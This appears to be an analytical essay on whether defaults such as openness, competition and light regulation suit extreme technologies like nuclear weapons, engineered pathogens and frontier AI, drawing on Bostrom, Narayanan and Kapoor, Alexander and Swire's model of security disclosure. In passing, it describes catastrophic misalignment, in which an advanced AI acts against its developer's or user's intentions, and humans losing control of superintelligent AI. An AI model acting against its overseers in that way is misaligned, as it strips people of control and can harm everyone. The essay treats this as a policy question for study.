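# Whether ordinary policy defaults such as openness and competition hold for extreme technologies

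## What are the usual policy defaults, and what makes a technology extreme?

A policy default, or heuristic, is a judgement that policymakers apply unless they have a special reason not to. Governments rely on defaults because they don't have time to analyse every new product from first principles, and because these defaults have usually worked well. Four dominate technology policy. Openness means making knowledge, code, designs or models available to anyone. Competition means that rival firms seek the same customers and may not collude. Light regulation means that inventors need no permission in advance, and that rules come later and stay narrow. Self-correction means that prices, reputation, lawsuits, insurance and public reaction reduce a harm after it appears.

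In the United States, these policy defaults took about a century to settle. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Congress set up a railroad regulator in 1887 and a trade commission in 1914, the government extended its oversight to finance and labour under the New Deal, and critics of this growth then won the deregulation of airlines, trucking and telecommunications. The result was a mixed system in which markets are the default and regulation is a correction. Officials developed that system for railroads, banks and food, and it may not suit nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or the most capable AI models, because a mistake with one of those might be too large to learn from.

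### The four defaults and their defenders

Openness is most firmly established in science. UNESCO's *Recommendation on Open Science* (2021) gives the standard argument that science becomes more efficient and its results easier to reproduce when outsiders can check and criticise findings. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) summarises an argument about long-run growth by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared that year's economics prize. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen knew that a technique worked without knowing why, while natural philosophers developed theory with little regard to practice, so one invention seldom led to the next. Growth accelerated once each group could draw on the other's knowledge. For instance, engineers used new findings about atmospheric pressure and vacuums to improve the steam engine.

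Programmers have their own case for openness. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) recalls assuming that anything as complicated as an operating system needed a small expert group, working in isolation until the product was ready. Then several thousand part-time volunteers built a good one, Linux, over the internet. Raymond deliberately tested the same approach on an email program called fetchmail and concluded that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". This means that with enough testers and co-developers, people will characterise almost every problem quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone.

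One successful project, run by the person who proposed the theory, is weak evidence. The economic figures cover more software, but they measure money rather than bugs. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), estimate that widely used open-source software would cost about $4.15 billion to write again and is worth $8.8 trillion to the firms that use it. Without it, they estimate, firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software. The $8.8 trillion figure is uncertain. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, and the foundation has about 1,500 member companies with a stake in the answer. Even the low end of that range is about 600 times the cost of rewriting the code.

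The case for competition is more familiar. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says competitive markets lower prices, improve goods, widen choice and give firms a reason to innovate. The International Competition Network's *Economic Growth and Productivity* (2018) explains that a firm that fails to improve loses customers to rivals and newcomers. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 prize with Mokyr, built a mathematical model of how competition leads to new ideas. In the model, the firm with the best product holds a patent on it and earns a monopoly profit. Other firms hope to earn such a profit themselves, so they spend on research until one of them patents something better and replaces the leader. Firms invest more when they expect to lead for longer, but the more they all invest, the sooner each leader is replaced. The balance between these two effects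 sets the pace of growth.

In this model, faster innovation is not always better. A newcomer whose product is only slightly superior can capture the leader's whole profit, so firms may spend more on research than society gains from it. They may also spend too little, since later inventors build on old ideas without paying for them. *Wider Benefits of Competition Policy and Enforcement*, an evidence review by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2025), reports that competition pushes managers to run their firms better, shifts business from weak firms to strong ones and drives innovation. In some studies the effect on innovation follows an inverted U, so more rivalry helps in concentrated industries and may hurt where rivalry is already fierce. The CMA has an interest in such findings and concedes that the size of the effects is very uncertain, but their direction is consistent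 across many countries and methods. The review has headings for newer papers on prices, profits, innovation, productivity and welfare, but none for safety.

Defenders of light regulation start from the limits of what a regulator can know. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. This knowledge is scattered among thousands of people, and it never reaches a central office because the statistics sent there leave out such details. Prices let people coordinate without collecting this knowledge centrally. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise without needing to know why. Hayek was arguing against the central planning of production, which is different from setting safety rules,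 and he granted that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command *scientific* knowledge.

The Clinton White House took a similar view of the internet in its 1997 framework for electronic commerce. It let private firms lead, partly because it thought rules for such a fast-moving technology would probably be out of date by the time governments enacted them. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, extended the approach to new technology in general. He argued that innovation should be legal by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict it in advance should bear the burden of proof. His main example is the internet, whose early managers barred commercial use until 1989. They meant well, but nobody could see what people were losing until the ban ended. A more cynical argument comes from the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 paper Carvão and colleagues discuss. He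 held that regulated firms have far more to gain from shaping the rules than scattered consumers do, so the rules tend to serve the firms.

Thierer allows an exception to his default when someone can make a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society. Elsewhere in the book he requires clear evidence of actual harm, a stricter test that is hard to meet before anything has gone wrong.

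The default of light-touch regulation still has many supporters in Washington. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supports President Trump's call for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues for light-touch rules to a Congress whose incoming members have shown interest in stricter ones. In September, before the November elections, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were already growing more willing to regulate how companies develop AI.

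Self-correction makes light regulation tolerable. If a firm sells a faulty heater, customers switch to another brand, the injured sue, the insurer raises the premium, and reporters and politicians start asking questions. A firm that foresees this will test its heaters properly before selling them. Thierer relies on this sort of pressure, above all on social norms and the common law, to deal with problems as they arise. Winter and Bullock say in *Radical Optionality* that AI developers have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophic failure, which would ruin their reputations and prompt regulators to act against them, but they doubt that this is enough. The threat of regulation can also put pressure on firms. In 1997 the Clinton White House asked internet companies to police their own handling of personal data, and warned that it would reconsider this approach if they failed.

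Sometimes the authorities correct a problem after the event. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices, and regulators then introduced new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that halt the market when prices fall too fast. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the case to show that societies can regulate new dangers as they arise. Mokyr goes further, arguing that a technology's bad side effects sometimes set off the search for their own remedy. But the Nobel committee notes in its summary that for problems like climate change, pollution and antibiotic resistance, this often requires well-designed policy. All of these pressures work only if people can notice the harm, trace it to somebody and survive it.

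### Five features of an extreme technology

An extreme technology is one whose worst plausible outcome would be very large, hard to reverse, and borne mostly by people who did not choose the risk. How fast the harm happens and how many people it takes to cause it also matter a great deal, because they determine how much time and how many opportunities there are to prevent it. It helps to consider these five features separately, because technologies combine them in very different ways.

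*Size of the worst case* refers to the harm from the single worst event rather than the yearly toll. Car crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but only a few at a time, and engineers have been able to study them and build safer cars. A nuclear war could kill more people in a day than car crashes do in a year.

*Irreversibility* covers damage that nobody can undo, such as a death or an extinction. It also covers published knowledge, such as a formula, which nobody can recall the way a manufacturer recalls a faulty heater.

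*Harm to bystanders* separates the skydiver, who accepts a risk, from the family living downwind of a chemical plant. Economists call the family's exposure an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. When a bar plays loud music until three in the morning, the owner and the drinkers are happy, but the people trying to sleep upstairs had no say in it. The price of a drink doesn't reflect their lost sleep, so the market alone gives the bar no reason to turn the music down.

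*Speed* is how quickly the full harm follows the first warning. Slow harms, such as those from asbestos, can be terrible, but they leave time for studies, lawsuits and new rules.

The fewer people it takes to cause harm with a technology, the more people have to behave well to prevent it. If only a government can cause the harm, diplomats know whom to talk to, but if any competent graduate can, safety depends on the least responsible person with the skill.

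A dual-use technology is useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, and terrorists have made bombs with it. The offence-defence balance describes whether an advance helps attackers or defenders more. If a video shows that a popular bicycle lock opens with a ballpoint pen, thieves can use the trick immediately, while owners benefit only once they have seen the video and bought a better lock. The video may do more good than harm if owners can replace their locks quickly, but otherwise it mostly helps thieves.

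### Five technologies compared

The scores below are rough judgements, and a higher score always means more danger. "Disputed" marks scores that informed people disagree about.

| Technology | Worst case | Irreversibility | Harm to bystanders | Speed | Few people needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | High | High | High | Low |
| Nuclear power | Medium (disputed) | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
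| Engineered pathogens | High (disputed) | High | High | Medium | High (disputed) |
| Encryption | Low (disputed) | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Frontier AI | Disputed | Disputed | High | Disputed | Disputed |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. A missile can reach another continent in about half an hour. The score in the last column is low because building a bomb takes the resources of a state, although a handful of people can launch it once the state has one.

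The argument over nuclear power is about how bad the worst case could be. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl killed a few dozen people fairly quickly and forced the evacuation of a large area, much of which remains empty. Estimates of later cancer deaths range from a few thousand to tens of thousands, depending on the assumed danger of very low doses of radiation.

Covid-19 spread worldwide within months and killed millions of people, which gives some idea of the harm a transmissible pathogen can do, whatever its origin. Biologists disagree about whether anyone could engineer a much worse one, and about how small and unskilled a group could do it.

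Encryption is in the table because officials once treated it as a serious danger, and the United States long controlled its export as a munition. The Clinton White House described strong encryption as "a double-edged sword" because it protects trade secrets and personal records but also hides the messages of criminals and terrorists from the police. Anyone can use it, and nobody can withdraw the mathematics. But the harm comes through individual crimes, and even a bad case would be far less destructive than a nuclear war.

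Disagreement is widest over frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement, quoted by Carvão and colleagues, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity, whose large effects will take decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. Winter and Bullock measure advances in AI capabilities in months. These two views conflict less than they seem to, because Winter and Bullock are describing what the models can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor are describing how widely people use them. Which matters more for safety depends on whether a given harm needs wide adoption or only one determined user. The number of people involved is also hard to score, because training a frontier model takes a large company but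 a single person can use one, and nobody has settled how much damage that person could do. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasises minimal burdens, but it also asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do.

The rows differ enough that there may be no single answer to whether the usual defaults hold for extreme technologies. A default might fail for every technology whose worst case is catastrophic, which would justify treating them all as exceptions. The formal case for setting a default aside is relevant to this possibility. A default might instead fail for pathogens but hold for AI. Or it might fail only when a technology has a particular feature. For example, openness might be dangerous where a few people can cause the harm but fairly safe where only a state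 can. In that case, policymakers can conclude very little from the fact that a technology is extreme, and they have to work out which feature would make each default fail.

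## When should a rule that usually works be set aside?

Most cities let almost anyone open a restaurant and cook whatever they like. If the food is dull, diners notice immediately and go elsewhere, the owner loses money, and someone else takes over the lease. But the same cities inspect kitchens, because diners can't taste salmonella and a bad case can kill them. City officials still believe in light regulation for restaurants, but they make an exception for mistakes that customers can't catch in time.

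### The conditions behind each default

All four defaults let people make mistakes and then fix them. This works well when mistakes are small, visible and reversible, and when the people who make them also bear the consequences. Society can then carry on after a mistake, and people have a chance to work out what went wrong and put it right. Those who might make a mistake also have a reason to avoid it.

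Openness works because readers find errors and build on good results. A wrong paper usually harms few people, and another scientist can refute it. Since published knowledge stays public, people must be able to fix the weaknesses it exposes, as when a software company patches a flaw before many criminals have used it. Even the most dangerous reader must also be unable to do much damage. Someone who publishes a finding seldom bears the consequences when a stranger misuses it, but people tolerate this because the harm is usually small.

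Competition improves whatever customers can judge. Airline passengers can compare fares and legroom, but they can't tell which airline is skimping on maintenance. If firms can save money on something customers don't see, and strangers suffer the consequences, competition rewards the firm that cuts the most. Competition also works only if failures stay contained, as when a bakery goes bankrupt and the town still has others.

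Light regulation works only if problems appear while there is still time to write the rules. The early internet, Thierer's main example, met this condition well. A badly run online shop in 1996 could lose its customers' money but do little other harm. Self-correction needs all four conditions at once, because people don't sue over a harm they haven't noticed, and courts can't collect more from a firm than it owns.

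A default can still work when one of the conditions it relies on fails. Trial and error works for cars, even though nobody can undo a fatal crash, because each crash is small and easy to see. The most serious mistakes are irreversible and so large that nobody gets another try.

### Trial and error with invented numbers

Suppose a technology yields 1 unit of benefit per round for 100 rounds, with a 1% chance of failure in each round. If a failure wipes out 10 units of benefit, people can expect about one failure and a net gain of about 90 units. They would probably do better in practice, because engineers would study the first failure and reduce the risk of another.

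Now suppose that the yearly benefits and the odds of failure stay the same, but a single failure wipes out all the later rounds and everything people had before they started. The chance of surviving each round is 0.99, so the chance of surviving all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

The result changes completely if the risk is 0.001% per round.

| Risk per round | If a failure costs 10 units | If a failure ends everything |
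|---|---|---|
| 1% | Net gain of about 90 units | 37% chance of surviving all 100 rounds |
| 0.001% | Net gain of almost 100 units | 99.9% chance of surviving all 100 rounds |

Whether 99.9% is good enough depends on how much people have to lose. Suppose that in each round people gain 1 unit if the technology works and lose everything, worth L units, if it fails. If the risk of failure is p, a round is worth (1 − p) − pL on average. That is positive only if L is less than (1 − p)/p, which is 99 units at a risk of 1% and 99,999 units at 0.001%. If everything is worth 10,000 units, the technology is a terrible bet at the higher risk and a good one at the lower. Two people could therefore care equally about survival and still disagree about whether to use the technology, only because their estimates of the risk differ.

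*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) uses the term "ruin" for losses that nobody can recover from. It treats precaution as decisive for risks of ruin and as one consideration among several for all other risks, including cigarettes. It also points out that even a tiny chance of ruin becomes a near certainty if people take it often enough. If the chance of ruin is 0.001% per round, the chance of surviving 100,000 rounds is 37%.

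This assumes that the risk never falls. If it started at 1% and halved every round, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98%. But people can't learn from ruin, so they would have to reduce the risk by studying near misses or testing on a small scale. People also disagree about which technologies carry a risk of ruin. The paper applies its reasoning to genetically modified organisms. Farmers had by then grown them commercially for about two decades, and many biologists would dispute that they belong in that category.

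The blogger Scott Alexander uses a casino to make a similar argument in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. A gambler can bet any amount on a coin flip, double or nothing, and guesses correctly 75% of the time. Each dollar bet returns $1.50 on average, so betting everything on every flip gives the highest average winnings. But after five flips there is a 76% chance that the gambler is broke, and the high average comes entirely from a few lucky runs. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the gambler bets half of their current money on each flip and typically gains about 14% per flip.

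Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets and that society should take nearly all of them. He believes, for instance, that excessive caution about nuclear power did great harm. He objects only to betting everything at once. If people tried ten technologies that each had a 50-50 chance of killing everyone, their chance of surviving all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

He doesn't treat this as an absolute rule. He notes that even the first vaccination carried some minuscule chance of producing a pathogen that killed everybody, and that a society that refused every such chance would never invent anything. So he too needs at least a rough idea of how likely ruin is.

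### Changing a policy without changing one's values

People with very different values can sometimes agree on how an unusual situation should change a policy. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) apply this idea in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which assumes for the sake of argument that AI far exceeding human abilities will arrive. They call their method a "vector field" approach, after a kind of map that has an arrow at every point, like a wind map. Here each point is a current political view, and its arrow shows which way the new situation should move someone who holds that view.

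In their notation, X is the weight a person gives to some value now, Y is a set of special circumstances, and f_Y(X) is the weight the same person should give that value in those circumstances. In their example, economic equality, a socialist might start with a high X and a libertarian with a low one. The function f might add the same amount to both, or it might change which kinds of inequality matter. The method is useful only if f follows some pattern. They concede that if superintelligent AI affected every ideology in its own way, f would be no more than a "lookup table".

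If somebody built a superintelligent machine, a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk. In ordinary life, people can give fairly little weight to compensating others in advance for the risks they impose on them, because courts can award damages after the harm. But a superintelligent machine would put everyone alive at risk, and if the worst happened, nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the girl should get a share of the benefits if things go well.

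The argument appeals to fairness, so it affects only people who already care about fairness. It works more like multiplying the weight a person gives to compensation than adding to it. If it tripled every weight, someone at 1 out of 10 would move to 3, and someone at 3 would move to 9, but someone at 0 would stay there.

They also see a danger in applying the principle too eagerly, because inventors often benefit strangers as well as endangering them. Charging innovators for the harm they cause to outsiders without rewarding them for the benefits could leave them with worse incentives than doing neither. A vaccine maker that had to pay for every side effect, but earned only a small share of what society gains from a prevented epidemic, might stop making vaccines.

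The method can weaken a default. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may have to consider how others could use their findings, whereas openness is simply celebrated in most basic research. The method can also strengthen the case for speed. Superintelligent AI might make people far richer and healthier, so the same paper gives more weight to developing it soon enough for people alive today to benefit. When the weights on safety and speed both rise, the method shows the direction of each change but not which should take priority. It also gives a reader who thinks Y will never happen no reason to change anything.

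### Drawing from the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom also describes circumstances in which several defaults would fail together. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have never drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and they can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

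Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb in fact requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. To persuade many colleagues to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, and that would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, bored and resentful physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. Scientists abroad would have found the method anyway. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed before governments could confiscate the glass and batteries.

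The hypothesis itself is more general. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone abhors.
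- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is involved.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global economic output lasting more than a decade.

If a technology made mass destruction easy for individuals, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, one malicious reader would be enough to make openness disastrous, and lawsuits and insurance would come far too late. Bostrom therefore advises policymakers not to assume that complete scientific openness is always best, or that the world can manage any technology's downsides after it is invented. He considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable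 to be confident that it is false.

Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence that new inventions are safe than it seems. If each of 100 major inventions had carried a 1% chance of destroying civilization, there would still have been a 37% chance of surviving them all. The historical record makes a high risk per invention unlikely, but it does little to distinguish a 1% risk from no risk. Future inventions may also be more powerful than past ones.

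In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) discusses a similar possibility that he calls "recipes for ruin". These are simple, cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover one eventually if institutions stay as they are. He admits this is partly an intuition and suspects it depends on training. Physicists and chemists have a sense of how much power is hidden in ordinary matter, while economists mostly don't.

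Nielsen also sees a problem with the urn, because whether a discovery is ruinous depends on what else exists at the time. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and long-range nuclear missiles would be less frightening if somebody had built an effective shield first. So preparation may turn some black balls grey. Nielsen doubts that this would always work, since some recipes might be extremely hard to defend against whatever order the technologies arrived in.

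Leaving the semi-anarchic condition has its own dangers. Bostrom says a general ability to protect against easily made weapons of mass destruction would require real-time worldwide surveillance, which in some scenarios would have to be in place before anyone invents the weapon. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such surveillance would probably do more harm than good even if people knew a black ball was coming. A state with that much power could stay rich without stopping pandemics, and it might even create them to keep its position. Vaccines and protective equipment offer some safety without a surveillance state.

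The risk of a worldwide tyranny is a serious objection, because such a tyranny might be as hard to reverse as many of the disasters it was meant to prevent. The objection is much weaker against Bostrom's narrower proposals, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. A society could adopt that rule and keep almost all its usual openness.

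### Making a single exception

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI, and critics sometimes accuse them of disliking technology. In *Are you anti-technology?* they reply that they publicly support nuclear energy and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. They think people who understand the dangers should be free to risk their own lives on a mad invention. They even approve of London's decision to burn coal during industrialisation, because industry raised living standards across the board, even though the smoke gave many people lung cancer.

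Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception for superintelligent AI because of its scope. They distinguish between gambling with your own life, your customers' lives, the lives of bystanders, and the lives of the entire human species. The coal example shows that harm to bystanders isn't enough to make them abandon the default, since many Londoners who breathed the smoke had never agreed to it. But London survived, grew richer and eventually cleaned its air, while humanity couldn't recover from extinction.

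Yudkowsky and Soares's position is consistent and hard to dismiss as a general fear of novelty. But scope can't justify the exception by itself, because almost any technology has some remote chance of killing everyone, as Alexander's vaccination example shows. They therefore add that the field is woefully immature and the odds of winning the gamble are awful. Someone could accept their point about scope but put the odds of disaster at one in a billion, and still want to treat AI like nuclear energy. Agreeing with them about the odds might also lead someone to extend the exception to engineered pathogens that could kill most of humanity.

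Alexander anticipates the objection that opponents of every technology claim theirs is a special case, as campaigners against nuclear power did. He answers in *Kelly Bets On Civilization* that people can still consider the particular case. Nobody would let Osama bin Laden open a supervirus laboratory on the grounds that most scientific research turns out well. That is surely right, but most cases are less obvious. Anyone who wants an exception for AI has to explain what makes it more dangerous than other technologies, and a critic can fairly ask how likely the danger is.

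### Can anyone estimate the odds?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction from AI well enough to guide policy. One of the three methods they consider is to look at a set of similar cases, called a reference class, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk of an accident from similar drivers. No comparable set of cases exists for human extinction caused by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but we can't learn much from either about whether humans would lose control of a superintelligent machine.

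The other systematic method is to use a precise model. Nobody has seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but scientists can estimate the danger because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies behave, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster, a person with training and a strong record in forecasting, put it at 0.38%. Even among the AI experts, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

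A good track record doesn't show whose estimates of rare risks to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing with confidence that the first was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

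They are right that these numbers can't support precise calculations. In the trial-and-error example, cutting the risk by a factor of a thousand turned a terrible bet into a good one, and serious people disagree about AI by a factor of at least a hundred. But even the lower estimates in the tournament are not reassuring. A 0.38% chance of killing about eight billion people means some 30 million deaths on average. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* warns against this sort of multiplication, which can turn a guess into an argument for almost any policy, and compares it to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is supposed to justify belief in God.

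Their objection is also a problem for anyone who defends the default by pointing to past technologies. If AI has no reference class, the steam engine and the printing press can't show that it is safe. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody could foresee those of printing or fossil fuels, and that society should "take the plunge". Alexander, who quotes him in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, answers that total uncertainty is no reason to expect a good outcome. People would also have no base rate for a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, he argues, but they would still be right to worry.

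Alexander shows how easily each side can find a comparison that suits it. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his account, each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100%. He is less convincing when he says that someone with no information should assign a probability of 50%. Earlier in the same essay, he rightly mocks listing 100 possible outcomes and giving each a 1% chance. Assigning 50% each to "disaster" and "no disaster" repeats that mistake with two outcomes.

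Narayanan and Kapoor have a better defence of the default. They believe that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions. This principle concerns the use of government power and doesn't depend on the odds of harm, so it still applies when nobody can calculate them.

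But the girl in Azerbaijan could appeal to a similar principle. An AI company that exposes her to danger is also acting on a controversial belief, that its product is safe enough, and she has had no chance to reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the principle limits governments rather than companies. But governments routinely protect people from risks that private firms impose on them, and few people think a nuclear power company should be free to build a reactor unless its neighbours can prove it will melt down. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but think it needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm does.

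They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. That is a prediction about an unprecedented situation, and it faces many of the same difficulties as the forecasts they reject. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede deep uncertainty about whether any policy, including inaction, will help or harm, and by how much. They propose that governments favour robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

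This test is sensible, but openness and competition don't clearly pass it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list competition and the open release of models among the measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. They expect early warning systems, whistleblower protection and mandatory accident reports to help in either case. Their argument undermines the case for policies that rely on a precise probability of doom, but it supports openness and competition only provisionally.

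It also gives governments a strong reason to find out more. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for instance, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. In that scenario, an advanced AI does terrible harm by acting against the intentions of its developer or user.

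The trial-and-error example shows how valuable such research could be. Suppose everything is worth 10,000 units, and there is a 99% chance that the technology is harmless and a 1% chance that it carries the 1% risk per round. People who use it immediately for all 100 rounds gain about 36 units on average. If they instead spend the first five rounds on a test that reveals whether it is harmless, and then use it only if it is, they gain about 94.

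No such test exists for superintelligent AI, and Nielsen explains why even good evidence may be hard to get. If a human can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding that route didn't require superhuman intelligence. People who think of a convincing route may also be wise to keep it to themselves.

Policymakers can examine some of the conditions a default depends on without estimating the chance of extinction. They can ask whether a developer could withdraw a product after releasing it, whether outsiders would notice a failure early, and who would pay for the damage. For example, a government can check a company's finances to find out whether it could compensate the families of a million victims. The answers will show whether people could recover from a disaster, but not how likely one is.

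## Does publishing dangerous knowledge make people safer?

Openness is the default that people set aside most readily in a war. American posters in the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships, and nobody thought the navy should publish its sailing times for outsiders to check. Computer security experts usually say the opposite, that there is no security through obscurity, because a lock that works only while burglars don't understand it is a weak lock. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, tries to work out when each maxim is right.

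### When does a secret protect anyone?

Swire's model sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Publishing a weakness may alert attackers who would otherwise have missed it, and it may let defenders fix it or at least watch for trouble. Each effect can be weak or strong, which gives four cases, illustrated by the examples in the table.

| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
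|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers a little | Public domain: a street map | Open source: a design that hackers already understand |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the position of a submarine | Information sharing: a warning to banks about a new fraud |

The submarine's position should obviously stay secret, and the well-known design might as well be public. The warning to banks is a harder case because, like many dangerous discoveries, it helps both sides a lot.

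A secret defence works best when attackers can try only once, learn little from the attempt and can't pass on what they learn. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the theory, Swire (2001) imagines a pit in a path, hidden under leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it is much less useful against the second if the first got away and told them where it was.

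Most software fails this test badly. A hacker can probe a company's firewall remotely thousands of times, see immediately whether each probe worked and post the results online. Swire also imagines a program with twelve possible ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. A hacker with one copy has a 1 in 12 chance of getting in, but a hacker with twelve copies can try them all and is certain to succeed.

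Attackers sometimes learn nothing about a defense by attacking it. A burglar who walks past a hidden camera doesn't find out where it is. In 1917 British codebreakers read a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States, and they disguised how they had got it so that Germany would keep using the code. Swire therefore thinks surveillance methods often need to stay secret, even on systems whose software is open.

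Defenders can also make a secret useful again by changing it. If the householder moves the pit every night, yesterday's map is worthless. Similarly, everybody may know an encryption method, but each user has a different key and can replace it.

Defenders can also learn from attacks. A company that sees how hackers broke in can fix the hole, and bad publicity gives it a reason to do so quickly. But this helps only if someone knows how to fix it. Swire mentions periods when the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers wrote. Publishing the weakness at such a time would have helped more people read the messages without making any of them safer.

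By this reasoning, openness suits firewalls, mass-market software and encryption methods, while secrecy suits military bases, surveillance and any system that an enemy can attack in full only once, such as a national air defence network.

Security practitioners had doubts about the model. Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, complained that Swire used "attack" for two different activities, studying a program at home and breaking into someone else's network. He also thought the claims in Swire's paper were too vague to test. Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, pointed out that defenders can't easily tell how much an attacker has learned, and that a defender who guesses too low will keep trusting a secret that no longer protects anything. Swire agreed that attackers' knowledge is often hard to estimate.

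The model also assumes that the defender has a system to repair. When the dangerous knowledge is how to build a weapon, there may be no defence, or only a vaccine that doesn't exist yet. Swire's two effects are still the right ones to compare, but the result depends heavily on how fast anyone can respond.

### Software flaws and the deadline

Most of the software industry now handles flaws through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the program, and they write and test a repair, called a patch. On an agreed day they release the patch with a short public notice, and the researcher often holds back the technical details until users have had time to install it. If the patch takes too long, the researcher may publish anyway. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products,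 normally allows 90 days.

The lawyer Jennifer Granick was sceptical of this sort of delay in *The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications* (2005), which distinguishes limits on who hears about a flaw, when they hear and how much detail they get. She argued that if only trusted organisations hear early, every business will want to be one of them, somebody will leak the information, and those left out will be in more danger than those told. The secrecy ends anyway when the patch comes out, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. She also thought that by the time one researcher finds a flaw, others have very likely found it too.

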